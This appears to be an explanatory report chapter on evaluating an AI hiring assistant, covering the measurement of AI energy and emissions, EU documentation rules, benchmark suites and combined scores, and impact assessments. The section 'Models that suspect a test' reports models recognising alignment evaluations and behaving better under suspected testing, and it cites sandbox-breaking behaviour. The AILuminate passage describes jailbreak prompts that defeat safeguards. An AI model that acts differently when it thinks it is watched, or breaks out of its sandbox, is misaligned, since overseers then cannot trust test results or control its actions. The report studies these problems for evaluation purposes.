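Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, review the methods in use. The basic calculation has two steps:

energy = power × running time × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Power is the computing equipment's average power draw. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and power-conversion losses. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in CO2-equivalent, which expresses other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

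Suppose the vendor retrains the ranking model for ten hours on a server that draws 6 kilowatts, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. This uses 6 × 10 × 1.2 = 72 kWh. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) gives 2023 carbon intensities of 0.364 kg per kWh in Germany and 0.038 in Sweden. Retraining would therefore emit about 26 kg in Germany and 3 kg in Sweden.

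Each input to the formula depends on what the tester measures. Software can read the consumption of a single chip but may miss the rest of the server. A meter on the whole building captures everything but doesn't show how much of the total comes from the assistant. The vendor might count running time for only the final training run, or also include the failed runs and experiments that led to it.

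Dividing the emissions by the number of requests gives a figure per request. A fuller account also covers:

- Water, which data centres evaporate for cooling and power stations consume in generating electricity.
- Hardware, meaning a share of the emissions from making the servers, spread over the years they are in use.
- Training, meaning a share of the emissions from creating the model, spread over all the requests it will ever answer.

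### Google's 0.24 watt-hours

In August 2025 Google reported, from measurements in its own data centres, that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy, emitted 0.03 g of CO2-equivalent and consumed 0.26 mL of water (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). A television uses that much energy in about nine seconds.

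The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of the 0.24 Wh total, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in demand, added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead added another 0.02 Wh. If Google had counted only the chips, and only in its most efficient data centres, the result would have been 0.10 Wh. Many benchmark studies count energy in a similarly narrow way, so two honest testers could report figures for the same prompt that differ by a factor of 2.4.

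Even Google's wider boundary excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the external network. Its water figure covers cooling but not electricity generation, which accounts for 69% to 99.8% of total water use in the regions that Llopis-Garcia examined.

The carbon figure also depends on how the carbon intensity of the electricity is calculated. A location-based figure uses the intensity of the grids that supply the data centres, which for Google averaged 345 g per kWh in 2024. A market-based figure also counts the carbon-free electricity the company has bought, which reduced Google's intensity to 94 g per kWh. Google used the market-based figure, so electricity for the median prompt accounts for 0.24 × 94/1,000 ≈ 0.023 g, and hardware and other sources add 0.010 g, for a total of about 0.03 g. With the location-based intensity, the total would be about 0.09 g, nearly three times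 as much.

The location-based figure is better for testing the hiring assistant because it changes when the vendor picks a smaller model or a cleaner grid. With the market-based figure, a provider that bought enough clean power could report zero emissions from electricity however much electricity its model wasted. Market-based figures still have some merit, because they count contracts for clean power, which can help pay for new wind and solar farms. Publishing both would let readers see how much of a low market-based figure comes from purchasing.

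Outsiders can redo that conversion because Google published both intensities, but they can't check the energy measurements. Google didn't disclose how many prompts it received, how long they were or which models answered them. The reported median can also be much lower than the mean. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model that used 0.2 Wh per prompt and 40% went to a large one that used 2 Wh, the reported median would be 0.2 Wh, but the mean would be 0.92 Wh.

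Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort a mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but calculating the total burden on the environment requires the mean and the number of prompts, and Google published neither.

Most developers disclose little about their models' environmental impact. In May 2025, according to the French regulator Arcep (2025), 84% of 754 models came with no environmental information, and only 2% came with direct information such as energy measurements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what that figure includes.

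### A life-cycle assessment and two open benchmarks

*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), by the French developer Mistral AI, takes a broader approach. It reports a life-cycle assessment, which tracks a product's environmental effects from raw materials onwards. Generating a 400-token response with Mistral's assistant (a token is a word or part of a word) emitted 1.14 g of CO2-equivalent and consumed 45 mL of water. It also used up scarce minerals equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony, the standard reference metal for measuring depletion. Training the model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

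Mistral's carbon figure per response is 38 times Google's, partly because the companies calculated emissions differently. The gap falls to about 12 times when both figures use location-based intensities, as Mistral's did. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the length of the responses, the size of the models or how each company counted manufacturing. Mistral called its study a first approximation, partly because no reliable inventory existed for the manufacture of AI chips. But two outside consultancies reviewed the work, and Mistral published a total as well as a figure per response.

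Open benchmarks are less realistic, but others can reproduce their results. AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY both run openly available models on standard hardware and measure the energy the chips use. AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, which keeps the comparison simple but leaves the chips underused. ML.ENERGY processes many requests together, as commercial services do. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold difference between published measurements for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), from about 0.3 to 1.7 Wh per prompt.

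AI Energy Score is good for choosing between models, while ML.ENERGY gives a better estimate of how much energy a model will use in service. Neither can directly measure a commercial model that its developer won't let others run. AI Energy Score found that models used about 30 times as much energy on average when they reasoned at length before answering. The vendor should therefore test the assistant with the settings that applicants will get, and turn off long reasoning for questions about closing dates.

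### Estimating emissions from a bill

The vendor probably rents its language model from another company, so it knows what it pays but not how much electricity the model uses. Such companies often estimate emissions from their spending, using an average for the whole computing sector. If the vendor paid €2 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost €2,000. After a correction for inflation since 2019, an Austrian sector average of 0.118 kg per euro would give about 190 kg of emissions. If the vendor negotiated a 50% discount, its estimated emissions would fall by half, although the servers did the same work. The estimate would stay the same if the servers moved to a cleaner grid and the price didn't change.

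Llopis-Garcia proposes counting tokens instead. For a mid-size model on a grid with the world's average carbon intensity, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Five open models in ML.ENERGY's data average 0.119 kWh of chip energy per million tokens of output.
2. Multiplying by 1.5 for the rest of the server, 1.1 for idle machines and 1.2 for PUE gives 0.236 kWh.
3. At 0.483 kg per kWh, this emits 0.114 kg. Hardware and the construction of data centres bring the total to 0.119 kg.
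4. Most tokens on a bill are input, which takes about 30% as much energy per token as output. If 85% are input, and allowing for the input energy already included in the benchmark, a billed token counts as 0.302 of an output token. This reduces the figure to 0.036 kg.
5. A share of training adds 0.003 kg, for a total of 0.039 kg per million billed tokens.

For the same purchases, spend-based estimates are 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as this method's. The method's lower figures are unconfirmed, because nobody has tested it against metered energy. Step 1 assumes the most efficient setup that still generates at least 20 tokens a second for each user, and a less efficient one would multiply the final figure by 2.8. Published estimates of energy per query are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high as the method's for mid-size models, and Llopis-Garcia concludes that the method's central value is more likely too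 low than too high.

The training share is even less certain. It is Meta's disclosed emissions for training one model, divided by the number of tokens that a different model, from OpenAI, would process in a year at the rate of its first three weeks. Llopis-Garcia acknowledges the mismatch, which exists because no developer has published both numbers for the same model. The method's main advantage is that an auditor can trace every step and replace an assumption when a better figure appears.

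### The hiring assistant's billion tokens

Suppose the assistant uses a billion tokens a year. With 30,000 applicants, that is about 33,000 tokens each, which is plausible because the software sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far with every new message. At 0.039 kg per million tokens, the assistant emits 39 kg a year, or 1.3 g per applicant. Other models and locations give these annual totals:

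| Where the model runs | Small model | Mid-size model | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.8 kg | 7.1 kg | 29 kg |
| Germany | 8.9 kg | 30 kg | 115 kg |
| World average | 12 kg | 39 kg | 147 kg |
| Singapore | 12 kg | 40 kg | 151 kg |

Choosing one of the largest models over a small one multiplies emissions by about 13, and running a mid-size model in Singapore instead of Sweden multiplies them by nearly six. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals, since an error in the assumptions about servers would affect every cell similarly. But size is only a rough guide, because the most efficient large model in the data uses about as much energy per token as the least efficient mid-size one. The vendor should also check that the smaller model still answers applicants correctly, in Swahili and Indonesian as well as German.

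Estimates of water use depend even more on accounting conventions. In Oregon, which gets much of its electricity from dams, a billion tokens on a mid-size model would consume about 680 litres if the tester counts evaporation from the reservoirs, and about 46 litres if not. Llopis-Garcia reports both figures because the published evidence doesn't settle which is right. Local scarcity matters too. Under one standard weighting, a litre consumed in Texas is equivalent to about 12 litres in Ireland, but it is very uncertain when applied to a whole state or country.

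The boundary also affects which emissions count as the assistant's. If the vendor had 50 developers who used AI agents to write code, the agents would emit about 2.1 tonnes a year with a mid-size model, over 50 times as much as the assistant. A requirement about "running" the assistant would not cover these emissions.

### How low is low enough

The vendor cannot determine from a figure of 39 kg whether it has met its duty, because there is no agreed threshold for the emissions of an AI system. AI Energy Score awards stars by comparing models with each other, so a wasteful model could earn a good rating if the others waste more energy.

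A threshold for each prompt could be met while total emissions grew. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, through changes to the models and better use of the machines. A 33-fold increase in similar prompts would cancel that gain. Llopis-Garcia reports that the International Energy Agency forecasts data centres focused on AI will use about 465 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. Efficiency may contribute to this growth by making AI cheap enough for new uses. Requests are also changing. A short chat exchange takes about 1,200 tokens, while a single request from a coding agent takes about 85,000.

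The company could choose a limit per use, a limit on the total, or a requirement that the assistant do the environment more good than harm. The thresholds below are invented.

| Criterion | Example | Result now | Result with ten times as many applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per use | No more than 2 g per applicant | Pass, at 1.3 g | Pass, at 1.3 g |
| Total budget | No more than 50 kg a year | Pass, at 39 kg | Fail, at 390 kg |
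| Net benefit | Lower emissions than hiring without the assistant | Depends on the comparison | Depends on the comparison |

A per-use limit suits the vendor, which chooses the model but not the number of applicants. Each applicant should count as one use, because a limit per token would not stop the assistant from padding its replies, and a limit per prompt would be easier to meet if the assistant made applicants ask three questions instead of one.

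A total budget reflects the effect on the climate better than an average does, because warming depends on total emissions. But it can penalise an employer for hiring more people, even if the assistant has replaced a more wasteful product. It can also distract from larger sources of emissions. A logistics company's lorries emit vastly more than 39 kg a year, so arguing over the assistant's budget would be a poor use of its environmental staff's time. A budget makes more sense for the company that provides the language model, because that company serves thousands of such assistants and decides how many data centres to build.

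Net benefit is the most ambitious test and the easiest to manipulate. Kim and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether AI saves more energy and resources than it consumes. Suppose the chat spares 50 applicants a 40-kilometre drive to an information day. At 150 g per kilometre, this saves 300 kg, far more than the assistant emits. But if the assistant also attracts 100 extra applicants who drive the same distance to an interview, they add 600 kg, twice the saving. The result depends on what would have happened without the assistant, which is as hard to establish here as for effects on employment.

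A fair calculation would also count harmful uses. Carbone 4, one of the consultancies behind Mistral's assessment, proposes that technology companies disclose a "green share" of their customers, because some of the activities AI assists are highly polluting. Llopis-Garcia requires companies to report their emissions before subtracting any they claim to have avoided. This rule is sensible because it stops speculative reductions from hiding measured emissions.

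### What EU law makes providers document

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind the assistant's chat, to record energy use, but sets no limit on it. *Annex XI* (2024) requires the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The wording is unclear about whether this covers only training or also the model's later use. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training, and notes that amendments to the Act in July 2026 left it unchanged.

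The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, takes a similar approach. Providers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, but can enter "N/A" if their hardware or computing supplier withholds critical information. For use after training, they report only the amount of computation in a benchmark task, not the energy used. The form doesn't cover emissions either, and the Green Software Foundation, an industry group, criticises the Act for not requiring providers to measure them.

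Few people may see even these figures. The EU's AI Office can request them, for itself or for a national authority, if it states a legal basis and needs them for its work, and the recipients must keep them confidential. The form specifically mentions authorities that are checking a high-risk system built on another company's model, such as the hiring assistant. A German inspector could therefore obtain the training energy figure for the assistant's language model, but the form gives the vendor no right to it, and applicants have none either.

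The employer may have to report emissions under a different law. EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million must disclose emissions from their significant categories of purchases if climate change is material to their business. According to Llopis-Garcia, revised reporting standards will call for these companies to show purchased cloud computing and data-centre services separately from 2027, where applicable. The hiring assistant's 39 kg would hardly be significant on its own.

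Technical standards could eventually supply common methods. The European Commission has requested standards under the AI Act on saving energy and other resources, but they are not yet available, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission is also working on a measurement framework and a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

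Other bodies have moved faster. The G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists a method from the telecommunications bodies ITU and ETSI for assessing an AI system's whole life cycle, and an IEEE project on reporting energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency. These would help testers use the same boundary for what they measure. As the overview describes them, they cover how to measure an impact but don't limit how large it can be.

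The EU is closer to setting environmental limits for data centres than for AI models. In September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme for data centres with a computing capacity above 500 kilowatts, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* describes grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the first labels should appear in 2027. A consultation on minimum standards runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*. Such standards would give inspectors a threshold to enforce, but a data centre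 with an A grade could still run one of the largest models for a simple task, such as telling applicants a closing date.

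## Benchmarks and combined scores

Tests of the four groups of duties give results in different units, such as a failure rate for respect, percentage points for fairness and kilograms for emissions. A logistics company comparing ten hiring assistants may want a single score for each. A benchmark suite, a collection of benchmarks with rules for combining the results, can provide one. Its makers choose the test items, word the prompts, score the answers, convert the scores to a common scale, weight them and rank the systems. Each of these choices can change which system comes first.

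### From the AI Act to a score

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, built an early benchmark suite for the EU's AI Act. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, matched each to the relevant articles, translated those articles into technical requirements for language models, and looked for existing benchmarks to test the requirements.

Some of the benchmarks closely match the legal requirement they test. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so the suite tests a model with 74 yes-or-no questions about whether it is human, some of them deliberately misleading. The score is the share of questions on which the model denies being human.

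Others are much looser. The Act requires providers to document what a model can and can't do. The suite scores this requirement with tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and programming, and counts the result under transparency. A provider that honestly documented a weak model would meet the legal duty and still get a low score.

Several requirements have no test. The researchers found no adequate tools for measuring explainability or how easily people can correct a system's results. They also concluded that the first principle, which covers human dignity, autonomy and oversight, imposes no technical requirements on a model, so the total excludes it.

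A test that can't detect a problem also distorts the combined score. All twelve models got a perfect score for protecting personal data because the benchmark couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. One of them was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. The year before, Nasr and colleagues had extracted thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT.

When the researchers couldn't run a benchmark on a model, they left that benchmark out of the model's average. This in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on the missing benchmark as on the others, so a developer isn't penalized for withholding access.

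GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and two small models shared the lowest, 0.72. Developers have since replaced all twelve models. Guldimann and colleagues said they wanted to show where models and tests needed work, not publish a ranking. The method is still a useful example of how much interpretation it takes to turn a legal text into a score.

### One scale for different units

The suite converts every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. This is simple for a share of correct answers but harder for a measure like emissions.

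Suppose a buyer gives a score of 1 to the cleanest option in the earlier estimates for the hiring assistant, 1.8 kg a year, and 0 to the dirtiest, 151 kg. The assistant's 39 kg then scores

(151 − 39) / (151 − 1.8) ≈ 0.75

The buyer could instead give equal credit for every halving of emissions:

ln(151/39) / ln(151/1.8) ≈ 0.31

The first scale counts every kilogram equally, which fits the effect on the climate. The second gives credit for proportional improvements, which may better measure a vendor's effort. Neither scale is wrong, but the assistant looks fairly clean on one and dirty on the other.

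Both scales also depend on which options the buyer includes. If the buyer adds a rival that emits 300 kg, the assistant's score on the first scale rises from 0.75 to 0.88, although its emissions haven't changed.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose assistant A scores 0.9 on three groups of duties and 0.3 on the fourth, while assistant B scores 0.75 on all four.

| Rule | A | B | Value judgement |
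|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | A gain on one duty makes up for an equal loss on another |
| Geometric mean | 0.68 | 0.75 | A loss matters more where the score is already low, and a zero on any duty makes the total zero |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.75 | Nothing makes up for the worst result |
| Number of duties scoring at least 0.8 | 3 | 0 | Only passing matters, so 0.75 is no better than 0.3 |

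The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which for A is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.68. B ranks higher on this measure, as it does on the minimum. A ranks higher on the number of passes when the threshold is 0.8, but a threshold of 0.7 would reverse that order.

The minimum is the strictest of these rules, but it is sensitive to chance. If each of B's scores has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the four will average about 0.70 even though B's true level is 0.75 on every duty.

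None of the four rules accounts for which duty has the 0.3. If A scored 0.3 on the environment, a buyer might reasonably choose it, since the assistant's emissions are tiny compared with those of the company's lorries. If A scored 0.3 on how it treats applicants, the buyer should reject it. Weights can express part of this difference, and a separate minimum for each duty can express more. Some human rights assessors refuse to average across rights.

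Guldimann and colleagues took simple averages at every step, reasoning that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. That supports equal weights, but it supports averaging less strongly, because the Act doesn't let a provider make up for discrimination with good data protection. Averaging in steps also creates weights that nobody chose. Fairness contains two requirements, so each counts for a tenth of the overall score. Transparency contains four, including telling people that they are talking to an AI, so each counts for only a twentieth.

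Ranking the models by their lowest published score on the five principles, instead of their average, changes the order considerably. Yi-34B falls from joint sixth of twelve to eleventh because it scored only 0.46 for transparency. The average hid this low score partly because every model scored at least 0.96 on both privacy and wellbeing, which make up two-fifths of the total.

An average can also hide a trade-off between duties. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained models to analyse faces. Differential privacy improved the privacy scores on all four datasets, but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, the last by up to 33 percentage points. Depending on the weights, a score combining these measures could rise, fall or stay the same.

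### Grades relative to other systems

AILuminate, a suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives grades instead of a score. For each language it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 for the official test, which are kept secret to make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. The prompts cover twelve hazards, including violent crime, hate, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. A group of language models judges whether each reply violates the suite's rules.

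The grade depends on how a system's violation rate compares with a reference system's. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the two safest small models that anyone can download. A system is "Good" with 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, "Very Good" with fewer, "Fair" with more, and "Poor" with more than three times as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, a violation rate below 0.1%.

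A buyer who saw only a system's grade would probably think the system safer than its violation rate indicates. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which adds prompts written to get round a system's safeguards, "Good" covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%. The reference system's rate is therefore about 15.4%, and a system can be graded "Good" while giving a forbidden reply to more than one prompt in five. The rate in ordinary use would be far lower, because these prompts are meant to provoke bad replies.

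The published grades in English are for systems that developers have since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "Very Good", GPT-4o received "Good", and no system received "Excellent". Mistral Large received "Fair" by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output, which is a good reason to test the whole system that people will use.

Of the 39 systems in the jailbreak test, 35 received lower grades under deliberate attack than under normal prompts. Six of those dropped by two grades, and no system scored above "Good" under attack. MLCommons withheld the systems' names because the benchmark was still a draft, so buyers can learn that safeguards are generally fragile but not which products to avoid.

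The judge's errors add uncertainty. MLCommons reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If the second figure meant that the judge wrongly marked 29.7% of all harmless replies as unsafe, even a perfectly safe system would be graded "Fair". But three systems were graded "Very Good" under normal prompts, so MLCommons must have measured these rates on harder replies or defined them differently. Either way, a buyer shouldn't read much into a small difference between two systems.

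AILuminate would give the logistics company little information about its main worry. MLCommons leaves bias out of this version because the test consists of single exchanges, and it considers bias a hazard that needs longer context or repeated interactions. The suite also has no results in German, Swahili or Indonesian. A later suite may cover cultural differences more fully, since MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) announced a culture-specific benchmark for summer 2026.

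### A score for a country

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* combines scores in the same way, but it assesses countries. For the 2026 edition, Adeleke and colleagues had more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators gather evidence on 135 countries and territories. The index has 38 indicators. Of these, 37 belong to one of five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Each dimension has three pillars, and its score is

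0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions

Enabling conditions include the rule of law, cybersecurity and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. A country's raw score is the average of the five dimensions. The last indicator is a penalty for governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. One documented case reduces the score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. The penalty affects 35 countries.

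A government with a raw score of 80 and four such cases would score 72, ahead of a government with a raw score of 70 and no cases. The first case lowers its score by 4% and the fourth by only 1%, so a government that has already deployed three unacceptable systems would lose little in the index by deploying another. The index also relies on public reports, which Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge may be scarce where civil society is weak or access to information is restricted. Some of the most secretive governments may therefore escape the penalty.

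The pillar weights build on an exercise for the first edition in which each team member divided 100 points among the pillars. Civil society gets only 10%, partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because the data are less complete. Gaps in the data are a sensible reason for caution, but they don't make civil society less important.

An independent check compared the published ranking with 47 rankings that used different scales, weights and rules for combining scores. Under the methods closest to the index's own, about 35% of countries moved by more than ten places. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the pillars with a geometric mean had the largest effect, because a geometric mean penalises countries that do well on one pillar and badly on another.

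The published ranges leave out the geometric means. They come from 15 variants with arithmetic means and exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that arithmetic means suit a field in which many countries still score zero on some indicators. That is reasonable, but it means the ranges don't show how much a country's rank depends on letting good policy make up for an absent civil society.

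Among the countries where the hiring assistant operates, Germany ranks 6th (range 6th to 8th), Kenya 50th (50th to 59th) and Indonesia 53rd (47th to 56th). The ranges for Kenya and Indonesia overlap, so their order is uncertain.

The same version of the assistant, with the same ranking model and faults, could run in all three countries. Germany's better laws don't make it less likely to wrongly reject a qualified woman unless somebody uses those laws to make the vendor fix the assistant. The index records whether policies and institutions exist and what they contain. Adeleke and colleagues say it doesn't directly assess whether they work or how AI systems affect people. Policy documents alone can earn 16 of the 22 points for each policy indicator, or about 44% of a country's raw score.

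Companies can also differ greatly from their home countries. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put the French developer Mistral last on safety, although the EU is a leader in regulating AI safety. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators by averaging seven experts' assessments, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Its grades are more relevant to the hiring assistant than a country's score, since one of these companies may supply the language model, but they don't cover the vendor's instructions and ranking model or the recruiters who use the assistant.

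### Weak tests and missing results

Combining scores can't make up for weak tests. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean et al., 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define them clearly. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so a small lead on any of the other benchmarks may be due to chance.

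Truong and colleagues cite an audit that found more basic faults in widely used tests of bias, including typing errors, missing words and comparisons between groups that weren't comparable. Bean and colleagues responded with eight recommendations and a checklist for benchmark designers. These should improve new benchmarks but won't repair the old ones that people keep using so they can compare their results with earlier ones.

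Developers seldom publish comparable results on responsibility. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. The Stanford suite ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models so that their results could be compared.

A shared suite hasn't changed what developers report. Stanford HAI compared seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on common tests of ability, but a table of nine safety and responsibility benchmarks was mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Stanford HAI notes that developers also test safety internally, and that a fairness metric for hiring may not suit a hospital. These points explain some of the gaps, but tests of whether a model refuses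 dangerous requests apply to nearly every chatbot.

Disclosure more generally has got worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what developers reveal about their models, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The developers that outsiders most want to test may also refuse. One MLCommons results page lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for AILuminate but gives no results for them, because their providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

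### Safety scores that follow ability

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) used standard tests of ability to give each of many models a single capability score, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on several popular safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but results on others, such as some tests of bias, did not. The title refers to the risk that developers will present general capability gains as progress on safety.

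A correlation between safety scores and general ability is a problem of discriminant validity, but it doesn't alone make a benchmark worthless. For example, a hiring assistant that understands Swahili better will mislead fewer applicants in Mombasa. The correlation matters when a buyer treats the score as evidence that the vendor took particular care. It would be fairer to compare the model with others of similar ability. If these average 0.90 on a safety test, a score of 0.91 is little evidence of the vendor's efforts.

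COMPL-AI includes TruthfulQA and several direct tests of capability, so part of its compliance score measures capability by design. The smaller models it evaluated also generally did poorly on robustness and safety.

In September 2026, the American research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method that checks benchmarks one question at a time. It is meant to identify which capabilities each question measures, so that researchers can build smaller, more focused tests. It could help them separate questions about safety from questions that mainly require knowledge, but they would still have to decide what "safe" should mean.

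Benchmarks also become too easy. On Stanford's suite, most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and Stanford HAI suggests that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to distinguish them. Harder questions would spread the scores out, but if the difficulty comes from obscure facts or complicated instructions, the test will again reward general ability.

### Models that suspect a test

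Test results often fail to predict real-world performance, according to the summary of an international report on AI safety in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026). One reason is that test conditions differ from real use, and a capable model may detect the difference.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a November report in which Anthropic said the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

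Suspicion of being tested affects a score only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose the hiring assistant's chat is disrespectful in 2% of conversations when the model suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of the benchmark's conversations, the measured failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, which is under the company's 5% limit. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the failure rate in real use is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%.

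Artificial prompts like AILuminate's are probably easy to recognise as tests. The vendor could make its test more realistic by replaying the opening messages of real applicants who have consented, with the same instructions and vacancies that the live system uses. It could also compare failure rates between conversations in which the model mentions a test and those in which it doesn't. That comparison would miss cases where the model detects a test without mentioning it, so the vendor should also have raters check a sample of live conversations after release.

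### Keeping the parts visible

Publishing the separate results along with the total lets buyers apply their own weights. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, does this with 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Its public platform and "AI Nutrition Label" let readers trace a total back to the metrics and conversations behind it. Simulated users talk to each model over several turns, and a language model scores the replies. In 83.3% of cases, most of the experts who reviewed the case agreed with the language model's judgment (kappa 0.667).

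The separate results show differences that a single average would hide. Across ten models, the replies showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm, but only 15.9 points for being helpful. The models' ranking changed with the scoring weights and the simulated user's age.

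But each model's score on a single metric rests on little evidence. The researchers ran 48,540 conversations, or six per metric for each model if spread evenly. A model that behaved well in all six could still behave badly nearly 40% of the time. A company that cares most about one metric, such as whether an assistant respects a user's decision, should use the platform to find candidate models and then run several hundred conversations of its own on that metric.

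## Impact assessments

A benchmark gives the hiring assistant the same score whoever uses it, but the harm from its errors depends on the job. Suppose a test finds that the ranking passes over 5% of qualified applicants. If the job is seasonal warehouse work, most of those applicants can find something similar within a week. If it is an apprenticeship that opens once a year and takes nobody over 24, a 24-year-old who is passed over will be too old to apply again. An impact assessment therefore covers where the company will use the assistant, whom it may affect, how badly, whether anyone can undo the harm, and who has to put it right.

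Assessors can also question whether to use AI at all. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers, includes a question near the start about whether less intrusive methods would give the same results. If a vacancy attracts 40 applications, for example, a recruiter could read them all in an afternoon, an alternative that no benchmark would reveal.

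### From scoping to residual risk

The network's members developed their three-phase method with Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) has promoted it since January 2025, and Croatia's data protection agency, AZOP (2025), has published a Croatian version.

In the first phase, planning and scoping, assessors describe the system's purpose, its data and the countries where it will run. They list the people it may affect, the rights at stake, the relevant court decisions and the safeguards already in place, and they decide whom to consult. For the hiring assistant, the list should include people who give up halfway through the chat, since they never appear in the company's records as applicants.

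In the second phase, the assessors make four judgements about each right.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| Exposure | Few of the people identified | Some | Most | Nearly all |
| Gravity | Minor | Significant | Serious | Serious or even irreversible |
| Effort to undo the harm | Trivial, such as time spent correcting a form | Some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress | Serious difficulty, such as loss of income | The harm can't be overcome, as with lasting illness |

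Probability and exposure determine the likelihood of harm, and gravity and effort determine its severity. A final matrix combines likelihood and severity into an overall rating for the right being assessed. The scale has four levels partly because assessors tend to choose the middle level when there is one.

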